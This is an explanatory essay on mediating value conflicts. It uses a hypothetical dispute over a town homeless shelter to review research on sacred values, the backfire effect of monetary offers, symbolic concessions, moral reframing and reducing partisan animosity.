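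Another way to improve bargaining over values is to change how people think about their opponent. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate a conflict over either values or resources. Some pairs received no intervention, and the others received one of three. The first drew attention to an identity the two people shared, the second drew attention to the costs of negotiating, and the third, called *other-affirmation*, had them think positively about each other beforehand.

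In general, pairs in the value conflict reached lower joint outcomes than pairs in the resource conflict, but after other-affirmation they reached higher ones. Stressing a shared identity did not raise joint outcomes in value conflicts, and neither did considering the costs, according to Schuster and colleagues. Differences in how hard people pushed their own solution and how much they traded across issues helped explain why joint outcomes were generally lower in value conflicts.

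The failure of appeals to shared identity matters because mediators often make them. On this evidence, a mediator in the town would do better to ask each side to name something it respects about the other than to begin with "You are all neighbours here." The supporters might say that the opponents turn up to every school meeting, and the opponents might say that some supporters have spent years volunteering with people who sleep outside.

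It isn't clear why other-affirmation works. Harinck and Druckman suggest that it made people less defensive about their opinions and also more concerned for themselves, which is surprising for an exercise in generosity. Illes describes earlier research by Rexwinkel and colleagues in which it improved people's handling of a conflict once it had given them a sense of shared identity. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that appealing directly to shared identity had no effect. Perhaps people have to arrive at that sense themselves. The experiment had eight conditions with only about sixteen pairs in each, so the reversal needs repeating.

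*Values and interests* (Harinck and Druckman, 2019), a later experiment by the same two researchers, added a mediator who was either directive, pressing the parties towards a settlement, or facilitative, helping them find their own. The affirmation was either explicit or implicit. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint outcomes. Explicit affirmation with a facilitative mediator also did fairly well, although that result was only a tendency. The benefit of affirmation therefore seems to depend on whether the mediator then directs or facilitates.

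Schuster and colleagues doubt that telling people to think positively about an opponent will work with every negotiator, and it may seem out of place in professional disputes. Thinking positively would be even harder for someone who has just called the other side cruel. Illes mentions an alternative called self-affirmation, in which people reflect on a personal strength unrelated to the dispute, such as a skill. It may make them more open to their opponents' beliefs, and it doesn't require them to praise anyone.

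### When anger works

Negotiators often give way when the other side gets angry. In *Be hard on the interests and soft on the values* (2012), Harinck and Van Kleef found that this happens in conflicts about interests but not in conflicts about values. In disputes about values, participants in their first study thought an angry reaction less fair, and participants in the second were more likely to respond to anger by retaliating or escalating.

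Anger is therefore a poor tactic for the supporter who accused the opponents of being willing to let people freeze. If the opponents are defending what they see as a duty to children, her outburst will probably make them fight harder.

If people give way to anger in a dispute about interests, recasting a moral dispute in those terms could make anger an effective tactic, though the experiments did not test this. The opponents might have resisted a furious speech about the town's duties, but concede five beds to the same speaker once the discussion is about beds. A mediator who recasts the dispute should watch whether people concede in response to anger or in line with the priorities they stated earlier.

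### Taking the morality out of an argument

The experiments on bargaining mostly gave people a motive. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether a message can change how moral an existing attitude feels. They ran three studies, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American participants. The first was about crime surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help employers decide whom to hire.

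Every participant read a neutral description of the technology. For some, the researchers added moral arguments against it, using words such as "harm", "bias" and "immoral". For others, they added practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient. In the first two studies, participants had given their opinions a week earlier, so the researchers could adjust for their prior views.

The table gives each message's effect compared with the neutral description, measured in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

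| Outcome | Moral message | Practical message |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the technology | −0.42 to −0.78 | −0.43 to −0.67 |
| Moral conviction about it | +0.16 to +0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Compromise in a game (third study only) | −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Both messages turned people against the technology to a similar extent. But the moral message made them see the issue as more of a moral matter, and the practical message made them see it as less of one. This decrease was small in all three studies and fell just short of statistical significance in the first study.

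In the compromise game, participants chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view, and that the two would reach a deal only if both chose the same policy. People who had read the moral message compromised less. They were also more inclined to support a politician who shared their view and refused to negotiate over it.

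Compared with the neutral description, the practical message did not make people more willing to compromise or more favourable towards a politician who was ready to bargain. So the results give a mediator good reason not to add moral language to a dispute, but much less reason to think that removing it will produce concessions.

This may be partly because the practical message, although it weakened moral conviction, left people more certain of their opinion (*d* = 0.20) and more extreme in it (*d* = 0.44). Someone who no longer sees the shelter as a moral outrage may still be completely sure it is a waste of money.

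The researchers also examined why the messages had these effects. The moral message raised anger and disgust, and the practical one made people think more about cost. People who thought more about cost tended to have weaker moral convictions. These were exploratory correlations, so they only suggest an explanation.

A mediator can't copy this method as it stands, because both messages were one-sided. A mediator who calmed a meeting by dwelling on the price of each bed would also turn people against the shelter. Neutral interest reframing would have to present gains and losses on both sides, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not test such a message. They also chose technologies that are less politicized than abortion or immigration, and leave open whether the results would hold for more divisive subjects.

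Illes states in a proposition attached to her dissertation that mediators should "address but not over-address" values. In the town, this might mean letting each side explain the duty it believes in, once and without interruption, before the mediator introduces the list of issues.

### Strangers and real enemies

In most of the bargaining in these experiments, the participants had no real dispute with each other. They took on a role, or a position about subletting, a few minutes before they had to defend it. Those who played travel managers had a code of values to uphold, and 94% of them agreed with every statement the researchers wrote to strengthen their commitment to it, but the hotel did not affect their own families.

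The experiments also leave out most of what makes an accusation of evil hard to answer. The rival travel company had never lied to the participant or insulted her in front of her neighbours, and she had no reason to think it would break the agreement. She also had no allies who would ask why she had given in, whereas an opponent in the shelter dispute who accepts the deal has to defend it to other parents at the school gate the next morning.

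*Transforming a Negotiation Framework to Resolve Conflicts among Older Adults* distinguishes making a deal from resolving a dispute. People making a deal have usually chosen each other as promising partners, and can go elsewhere if the talks fail. In a dispute, one party has already rejected the other's claim, so emotions are involved before the negotiation begins, and the problem remains if the talks fail. Some role-plays imitate a dispute, but the participants can leave it behind when the exercise ends.

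Schuster and colleagues also gave participants a score for every site and told them the rival's priorities, whereas people in a real dispute may hide their priorities, exaggerate them or not know them. The simulated rival behaved the same way whatever the participant did, and accepted only the best joint deal. Real opponents might refuse that deal out of spite or hold out for one that is better for themselves.

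Some of these simplifications could make interest reframing look worse than it is. The hotel task had a fixed list of sites, so participants could not agree on, for example, remote hotels with strict environmental standards or central ones that paid for local traditions. Real parties can add new issues to the negotiation. They may also know each other well enough to guess what the other side would accept, and they have more to gain from ending a quarrel that has gone on for years.

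The field study by Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen is some evidence that the difference between interests and values also exists outside the laboratory. But it compared negotiations about different kinds of issue, and did not test what happens when a mediator reframes a dispute. To test that directly, researchers would need to randomly assign some real disputes, in which the parties already accuse each other of wrongdoing, to a mediator who recasts them in terms of interests, and then check months later whether the agreements had lasted.

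## When talk of interests and payment makes the dispute worse

The gains from bargaining over interests in laboratory studies came mostly from people who had little at stake. But when researchers asked Israelis and Palestinians about exchanging something sacred for peace, adding money to the deal made many of them angrier and more supportive of violence against it.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

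People who hold a sacred value refuse to sell it. Their community treats it as infinitely important, so they are not allowed even to compare it with ordinary goods, according to Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Sacred values need not be religious. The researchers' examples include racial equality and individual autonomy as well as faith in God.

A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against a material good, as when someone sells a vote. A *tragic trade-off* sets one sacred value against another, as when a surgeon has one liver for two dying patients. Taboo trade-offs offend people because merely making the comparison does damage. Someone who works out how much money she would take to end a friendship has already shown she is a poor friend, even if she turns the money down.

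To test this, Tetlock and colleagues had 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who must decide whether five-year-old Johnny gets a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another child needed the same liver. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The researchers scored participants' outrage from 1 to 7.

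When Robert had to choose between two children, people were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). When he had to choose between a child and money, they were more outraged if he thought for a long time (4.48 versus 3.23), even if he then saved the child. Outrage averaged 3.43 when he saved Johnny after much deliberation and 1.51 when he saved him at once.

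A mediator who carefully weighs children's safety against the cost of a warden may sound callous, while the same care would sound respectful if the choice were between children's safety and the lives of people sleeping outside. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a decision easier, because people refuse to weigh them against anything else. An instant, angry refusal may therefore mean that the mediator has proposed something taboo, not that the party hasn't thought about it.

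Communities differ on what is taboo. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, students from political groups judged the sale of things such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but libertarians were hardly annoyed.

### Offering money for peace

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people whose support a real peace deal would need: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

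All the participants in the study opposed the compromises, but some were what the researchers called *moral absolutists*, people who rejected a compromise no matter how great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up any of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

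Each participant then judged one of three randomly assigned versions of a peace deal. The first was a bare compromise, the second added a material incentive, and the third instead added a *symbolic concession*, in which the other side gave way on one of its own sacred values. The researchers wrote two sets of deals for each group, and the table shows one set for each group.

| Group | Bare deal | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
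|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
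| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. For example, the settlers' deal without the concession already kept refugees out of Israel, so renouncing the right of return would change nothing in practice.

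The material incentive reduced outrage and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but it increased both among absolutists in all three groups: settlers, students and refugees. The increase among absolutists is known as the *backfire effect*.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518) and that a refugee would report joy at the news of a suicide attack (0.519). Among settlers, they cut intense support for a violent response to a quarter. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so people were probably responding to the recognition itself.

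Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Ginges and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and even then the average fall in settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant. They report significance tests and graphs for the backfire effect, but no odds. Absolutists may also react differently from other people for other reasons, such as greater or lesser distrust of the other side.

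The deals were also hypothetical, although they resembled proposals politicians in the region had discussed. An absolutist who rejected $1 billion a year in a survey lost nothing by it. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers usually can't make the outcomes of such choices real. The 2007 experiments therefore show how people react to an offer, but not whether they would turn it down if it were real. Still, the first reaction matters to a mediator, because an insulted party may walk out before anyone discusses the details.

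### What happened in other conflicts

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, list replications of the backfire effect in Iran, Indonesia and India. Members of the 2007 team took part in all of them, and the Iranian results are mixed.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 1,997 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others threatened Iran with more sanctions if it refused. About 14% of those asked about nuclear energy treated it as sacred. Among them, the money and the threats, analysed together, lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger participants expected from the Iranian public. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain the result.

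But neither money nor threats backfired when the deal was about nuclear weapons. Only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred, and a direct comparison of the two issues was inconclusive, so there may have been an effect too small to detect.

A larger study, in Northern Ireland, also failed to replicate the result. *Ritual Participation, Sacred Values, Violence and Intergroup Conflict* (Sousa, 2018) describes a survey of 972 people from strongly sectarian groups, including some current and former paramilitaries. The survey used the same three kinds of deal, and about two-thirds of the participants held the disputed issue sacred. The table shows how justified those participants thought violence would be in response to each deal, on a scale from 1 to 9.

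| Group and issue | Bare deal | With money | With symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unionists and loyalists, flags | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Unionists and loyalists, territory | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Nationalists and republicans, territory | 5.4 | 5.15 | 4.2 |

Sousa found no significant effect of either money or symbolic concessions, and suggests that the backfire effect may depend on intense, violent conflict, which has greatly diminished in Northern Ireland. Another possible explanation is that unionists' ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise. The significance tests also appear to compare nine groups when each comparison involved only three deals, so the drop from 5.4 to 4.2 may be stronger evidence of an effect than the tests indicate.

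A dispute over a homeless shelter is closer to the conflict in present-day Northern Ireland than to the one in the West Bank in 2007, so an offer of money might cause less outrage in the town than the earlier experiments imply. But the Northern Irish results don't support making such an offer, because money did little or nothing to soften people who held the issue sacred.

Sheikh and colleagues examined whether sacred values resist pressures other than payment, starting with the opinions of other people. In a survey of 1,200 Palestinians, they reminded some that fellow Palestinians strongly supported control over their own borders and airspace, and others that Israelis opposed it. People who did not hold this control sacred ranked it as more important after either reminder, while those who did barely changed their rankings. So if a mediator dwells on how fiercely the supporters object to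 moving the shelter, moderate opponents may become keener to move it.

However, absolutists can be open to influence from their own side. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die for both sacred and non-sacred values after learning that their peers were less willing than they were.

Waiting for tempers to cool may not help much either. Sheikh and colleagues did a second survey, of 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19. Those who held the right of return sacred said that the Palestinian exodus of 1948 felt more recent, though they were no worse than the others at estimating how many years ago it happened.

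### Does everyone have a price?

Some negotiation experts think people call their values sacred as a bargaining tactic. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes Leigh Thompson's view that truly sacred values cannot exist, because everyone "has their price". *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) raises a more moderate objection. Most of the research involved low stakes, and as the stakes rise people must become less absolute, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. The shelter's supporters probably wouldn't close the town's schools to pay for more beds, so they have some limit on what they would spend on a duty they call absolute.

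In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) reply that one can always explain a refusal afterwards as holding out for something better, such as glory, but that this explanation predicts nothing. They cite the Lakota Sioux, who despite their poverty angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they see their claim to the land as part of who they are.

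Their interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers are better evidence, because the researchers varied the price. They asked how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Interviewees found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still, which is the opposite of what we would expect if everyone had a price. They accepted modest help for a family that had lost an earner or a home, but a large payment would have made it look as though the bomber had acted for money.

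Sacred values can still give way. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Scientific American gives the example of organ sales, which people are more willing to consider when told that selling is the only way to prevent deaths. The objection may be right that few values are absolute in practice, but that doesn't mean a negotiator can overcome them by raising the offer.

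A mediator also cannot be sure who is an absolutist. Sheikh and colleagues note that payments for giving up the right of return had backfired even among people who did not call it sacred. The mediators Illes interviewed, however, found that some people who sound absolute do settle when holding out starts to hurt them. It is safer to begin by taking a refusal at face value, because treating a bluff as a sacred value loses the parties some time, whereas a mediator who names a price for a sacred value may lose the party's trust, which is more serious.

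### Apologies and other symbolic concessions

Atran and Axelrod suggest several alternatives to payment. One side can concede something that means a great deal to the other but requires little sacrifice, such as calling a people by the name it prefers. It can also apologize for whatever it sincerely regrets. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it would not discuss German reparations until West Germany had publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's speech was half-hearted, since it claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to start the process.

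An apology can make a dispute worse if people think it is insincere. In 2004 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologized for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed it on a few soldiers. Many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed his apology. Atran and Axelrod suggest trying out an apology in private first.

They also suggest ways to reinterpret a sacred value without abandoning it:

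- *Dropping outmoded claims.* Hamas's covenant cites the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. Its leaders admitted in private that the *Protocols* might not be factual, so Hamas could renounce them without giving up its cause.
- *Using ambiguity.* In the Second World War, the United States demanded Japan's "unconditional surrender", then interpreted the phrase in a way that let the emperor keep his title.
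- *Reordering priorities.* Abraham Lincoln was willing to postpone the emancipation of enslaved people in order to save the Union. Putting one sacred value first for a time did not mean renouncing the other.

These are historical examples rather than tests, and Atran and Axelrod don't say how often similar gestures failed. Symbolic concessions can also be hard for the side that makes them. Allowing headscarves in state schools would seem trivial to most Americans, but many French people would see it as a betrayal of their idea of equality.

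The politicians Atran and his colleagues interviewed also wanted more than symbolic concessions. Musa Abu Marzouk, a Hamas leader, said that an apology for Palestinian losses was important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said that if the Palestinian factions recognized a Jewish state, he would also want new textbooks and a border that kept the airport out of missile range. For both leaders, a symbolic concession made bargaining over material interests possible.

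A mediator can't apologize on a party's behalf, but can ask what each side could honestly say. Insincere apologies are a particular risk with an AI mediator, which can write a graceful one in seconds whether or not anyone means it.

### Which restatements would insult people at the shelter meeting

The field experiments tested offers, but a mediator can reframe a dispute around interests without making an offer. A mediator who tells an opponent "You want the children to walk to school safely" isn't asking her to give anything up. The backfire effect therefore doesn't prove that describing people's interests insults them.

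An offer can backfire even when it doesn't involve money. In two of the six sets of deals that Ginges and colleagues wrote, the material incentive was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence. A mediator might mention exactly this kind of interest, but it backfired among absolutists too. Like the payments, it was offered in return for giving up something sacred. Robert, the hospital director, caused outrage without making any offer, just by taking a long time to compare a child's life with money.

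This is a problem for the exercise in which each side divides 100 points among the issues. A supporter who thinks each bed could save a life may hear it as a question about how many lives a board seat is worth. The mediator should use points only for issues both sides have already agreed to bargain over.

The table lists some sentences a mediator might say in the town and the reactions these findings predict. Nobody has tested the sentences themselves.

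| What the mediator says | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| "If the council built a new playground, would you drop your objection?" | Insulting to an opponent who is defending a duty to children, because it offers to buy her off |
| "How many beds would you give up for a guaranteed opening in November?" | Reasonable to a supporter who sees the number as flexible, but insulting to one who thinks that each lost bed leaves a person outside |
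| "You want the beds open before the cold weather. Is the date one of the things we need to settle?" | Unlikely to insult, because she gives nothing up and can correct it |
| "Some of you are afraid for people sleeping outside, and some of you are afraid for the children." | Unlikely to insult, unless one side thinks the other's fear is a pretence |

The last sentence presents the dispute as a tragic choice rather than a taboo one, so the parties can take their time over it without seeming callous. That framing is honest only if both fears are real. If an opponent mainly cares about the price of her house, the mediator has credited her with a nobler motive than she has.

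The same spending can also be an insult or a mark of respect, depending on its terms. If the council offers to pay for a warden on the school route once the opponents drop their objection, it is trading the children's safety for their consent. If it says that the children should have a warden wherever the shelter goes, and pays for one even if the opponents keep objecting, it is accepting the duty they care about. The opponents could likewise say publicly that nobody in the town should have to sleep outside in January. They would concede nothing in the negotiation by saying so, and it would answer part of the accusation that they are willing to let people freeze.

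## Other ways to answer parties who call each other evil

If talk of trades would insult one of the parties, a mediator can set interests aside and work on the arguments people use, how they feel about each other, how they will behave, or how well they understand the disagreement. Researchers have tested some of these methods on tens of thousands of people but have barely tested others.

### Arguing in the other side's moral terms

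Moral reframing is based on the finding that people rank moral concerns differently. American liberals tend to care most about fairness and preventing harm, while conservatives care more than liberals do about loyalty, authority and purity. Someone who argues only from her own values may therefore fail to persuade an opponent.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did the best-known experiments on appealing to the other side's moral values. In a 2015 experiment described by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, they changed conservatives' opinions on same-sex marriage with a message that called same-sex couples "proud and patriotic Americans".

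Later tests have been less encouraging. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg, compared the ten most-cited ways of arguing for action on climate change. Among 13,544 Americans, the messages that worked generally shifted attitudes by one to four percentage points. A message about purity raised concern the most, by 2.47 points. If messages work by matching the listener's values, they should often affect one party much more than the other, but only 12 of 90 tests found a difference between the parties. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

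A well-known experiment on patriotic appeals for the environment has also failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The entry lists one attempt, by Voit and colleagues in 2026. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

One difficulty is choosing the right value to appeal to. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) note that earlier researchers assumed that people's politics revealed their moral priorities, for instance by giving conservatives a message about purity. Choosing well also takes practice. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students reframed messages more accurately after an online course on constructive dialogue.

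Moral reframing can also be dishonest. Suppose a supporter of the shelter who does not care about tradition tells the opponents that this town has always looked after its own. If she believes this, she is giving them a real reason, even though it is not her own reason for supporting the shelter. But she is misleading them if she lets them think she shares their attachment to tradition, and in a small town they may well find out.

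Even when the speaker is sincere, moral reframing might win an opponent over but leave her just as unwilling to bargain, now on the other side. The moral messages that Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested made people more convinced that the issue was a moral one and less willing to compromise. The researchers didn't tailor those messages to each listener's values, but they warn that moral reframing could have the same side effects.

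Moral reframing therefore suits a party who wants to persuade the other side in a genuine value conflict. A mediator can't use it on one party's behalf, but could openly ask both sides to try it, with questions such as "Why might someone who cares most about the children still want this shelter?" Everyone would know it was an exercise, so nobody would have to pretend. The experiments tested persuasion, so whether this would help in mediation is a guess.

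### Making the other side more likeable

Other researchers try to reduce affective polarization, or dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, without trying to change opinions. The largest comparison, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), tested 25 of the 252 ideas that academics and practitioners submitted, using 32,059 Democrats and Republicans as participants.

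The researchers measured animosity by asking participants how warmly they felt towards the other party and having them divide 50 cents with a stranger who supported it. They combined the two measures into an animosity score from 0 to 100. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points, about as much as animosity had grown in eight years. The table shows the four strongest treatments and some weaker ones.

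| What participants did | Reduction in animosity (points) |
|---|---|
| Watched pairs of British people bond despite political disagreements | 10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarization | 10.2 |
| Read that Democrats and Republicans share a national identity | 9.2 |
| Watched people from varied backgrounds talk about what others may miss about them | 9.0 |
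| Read that everyone shares the same moral foundations but applies them differently | 5.1 |
| Saw how much the two parties' views on eight policies overlap | 3.4 |
| Read that opponents hold their views because of painful experiences | 2.1 |
| Imagined the views they would hold if born into other circumstances | 1.8 |

*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes the British video, which was a beer advertisement. Six people state their opinions on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then work in pairs to assemble a bar counter. Each person sees a film of their partner's opinions only after this, and then chooses whether to leave or to talk over a beer. All three pairs stay. People who watched the video felt warmer towards their own opponents, which is encouraging. But a brewery was unlikely to broadcast a pair who walked out, so the video doesn't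 show how often people would stay.

Two of the four strongest treatments appealed to a shared identity, but stressing one did not improve deals in Harinck and Druckman's bargaining experiment. The results are compatible, because people can feel warmer towards someone and still refuse to concede. A mediator who tells the parties "You are all neighbours here" may improve the mood of a meeting without bringing an agreement closer.

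Warmer feelings didn't reliably improve other political attitudes either. Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat, and three of those four had reduced animosity. One of the three was the message about the exhausted majority. Another asked participants to write about someone in the other party whom they liked and respected, which resembles other-affirmation. Experts had forecast a correlation of about 0.5 between reducing animosity and reducing support for political violence, but the actual correlation was -0.02. Treatments that reduced animosity did tend to reduce opposition to cooperation between the parties, which is more hopeful for mediators.

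The effects faded quickly. Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments, including the seven strongest, about two weeks later. Six still reduced animosity, but the average effect had fallen to 32% of its original size. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. They then tried giving people several treatments in one sitting or repeating treatments later, but neither helped much.

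One explanation is that people return to the surroundings that made them hostile. Olson (2025), in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, reports that Westwood and his co-authors want changes in how politicians behave and in the incentives that reward conflict. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* describes a formal model in which polarization that took hold during economic stress persists afterward. In the town, a parent might leave the mediation feeling friendlier, then spend the next two weeks reading furious messages in a parents' group chat.

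Conversation seems to work better than messages, and Olson reports that Westwood and his co-authors consider it the most effective tool, though hard to scale. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* found that talking with a member of the other party about their idea of a perfect day reversed roughly two decades' growth in animosity, but the effect disappeared within three months. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* found that British voters who discussed politics with someone from the other side rated that side's supporters 1.19 points higher on an 11-point scale. The improvement was smaller when the partners disagreed, so mediators may see less improvement because their clients always disagree.

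It matters less to a mediator that the effect fades than it does to someone trying to change attitudes across a country. A short-lived effect is useful if it lasts through the meeting and the agreement can survive without it. This method suits disputes in which the sides dislike each other more than their differences warrant, and a mediator can combine it with correcting false beliefs about what the other side thinks. It cannot settle factual accusations, such as whether the council lied about the site.

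Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, dealt more directly with the belief that opponents are bad people. Participants read the life story of one political opponent, along with a message that everyone's political views come from their particular experiences and could change with future ones. This reduced cold feelings towards the other party among both Democrats and Republicans. In further experiments, it increased Democrats' compassion and reduced Republicans' anger, disgust and contempt, but did not make Republicans more compassionate.

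The two weakest treatments in the table used a similar idea, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit may depend on telling one person's story in detail. In the town, an opponent might explain that years ago someone attacked her near a badly run hostel. The supporters could still think she is wrong about the warehouse, but would find it harder to believe that she cares only about her own comfort.

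### Agreeing on conduct and leaving values alone

A mediator can also ask people to change what they do without asking them to change their beliefs or feelings. Illes, Naomi Ellemers and Fieke Harinck interviewed 19 Dutch mediators, who each discussed a value conflict from their own practice, usually between divorced parents, neighbours or colleagues. Twelve of the conflicts ended this way, with what the researchers call "concrete agreements establishing new norms", although one of those was still in progress and the mediator was predicting the outcome. Six ended in compromise and one without agreement.

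The dispute between the Dutch and Russian neighbours shows how a new norm differs from a compromise. A compromise might have allowed the Russian family half as many visits from relatives. Under the new norm, the Russians agreed to give notice of visits, so they could still put family first and the Dutch received the courtesy they thought neighbours owed each other.

To reach agreements like this, the parties have to say enough about their values to discover what behaviour would respect them. One mediator warned against pure negotiation techniques, because people who suspect they must negotiate about a value will refuse to yield. But another thought that *transformative mediation*, in which parties explore at length what a problem means to them, would have made his or her clients stand more firmly by their values. For these reasons, Illes advises addressing values without over-addressing them.

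In the interviews, nine mediators said they listed the parties' concerns or interests, but "making a list of interests" is also among the 15 techniques that interviewees thought might be counterproductive. Illes groups it with techniques that can make values too prominent. A mediator at the shelter meeting might therefore stop adding to the list once there is enough to work with.

Mediators also thought it wise to calm value conflicts. In other disputes, some encourage people to vent, or exaggerate how hopeless the situation is so that the parties protest that it isn't that bad. Several said they would avoid this when values were at stake, because the parties were already upset enough.

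They disagreed about bringing in experts. An accountant helped in one family dispute and a child psychologist in another. But when a lawyer who was also a preacher offered to intervene among members of an extreme religious group, they told him they already had a lawyer, Jesus. So the town might use experts on questions such as road safety and let residents decide the question of duty to homeless people.

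These interviews are a source of ideas, but they can't show that the techniques work. The mediators chose which cases to describe and may have remembered their successes. Of the 19 cases, 18 ended or seemed likely to end in agreement, whereas Illes cites a success rate of about half for conflicts over ideology. Nobody observed the sessions or asked the parties whether the new norms had lasted.

There is even less evidence for warning parties about what they could lose by not settling. Only three mediators mentioned threatening to end the mediation and one mentioned threatening litigation, so the good results that Illes reports come from four people at most. In a later chapter, Illes says a mediator can also warn the parties that a court would decide the outcome for them. Someone defending a value might settle to keep some influence over the result, or might welcome a judge's ruling because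 then she would never have to concede.

In older bargaining experiments, people generally gave way faster when they expected a third party to impose a decision. But in intense conflicts they settled more often when left to negotiate alone, and people who were anxious to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Those experiments were about scarce resources. Value conflicts are usually intense, and people usually lose face by giving way in them, so warning the parties of an imposed decision may do more harm there.

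Illes also gives an example of a threat that seemed to work once it was large enough. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, stood by a law that punished homosexuality with life imprisonment when Western governments cut aid. After a court annulled the law on a technicality, he warned that reintroducing it could provoke a trade boycott, and he reportedly considered softening the law. That may show that he would compromise his value if the economic threat was large enough, but a head of state under international pressure is a poor model for mediation, in which the parties are supposed to be free to refuse.

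To apply the search for new norms to the shelter dispute, return to the supporter who said, "You would let people freeze to protect your own comfort." The mediator could answer:

"You don't believe they care what happens to people on the coldest nights. What could they do to show you that they care, while you still disagree about the warehouse?"

The supporter might ask the opponents to back emergency beds in the town hall whenever the temperature falls below zero. The opponents might ask that whoever runs those beds answer the phone at night and warn the school about any problem. Neither side would have to change its mind about what the town owes to whom, and the supporter would not have to withdraw her accusation for the conversation to continue.

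This works only when each side can live by its values without preventing the other from doing the same. It suits opponents who feel that the council has treated parents with contempt, because the council can start consulting parents properly. It can't satisfy opponents who believe that any shelter without compulsory treatment is wrong, because opening one more considerately wouldn't meet their objection.

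### Showing people a more complicated question

People who call each other evil have often reduced a complicated question to a simple one. In *Get Complicated* (2020), Kugler and Coleman tested whether people who really disagreed would have a better conversation if they first read a more complicated account of the issue.

They recruited 88 people at a German university and paired each with someone who held the opposite view on abortion, euthanasia or the punishment of sexual offenders. Each pair had about 20 minutes to discuss the subject and write a joint statement that both could accept. Just before the discussion, both members of a pair read one of two kinds of text, which contained much the same information.

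The simple text on euthanasia came in two versions, each favouring the reader's side. The supporters' version presented a fatal illness and great pain as violations of a person's dignity, and the opposing view as a counterargument. The complex text was the same for everyone. It covered whether such suffering violates dignity and whether dignity is also violated if others end up deciding whether someone lives or dies, and it included an attempt to relate the two concerns.

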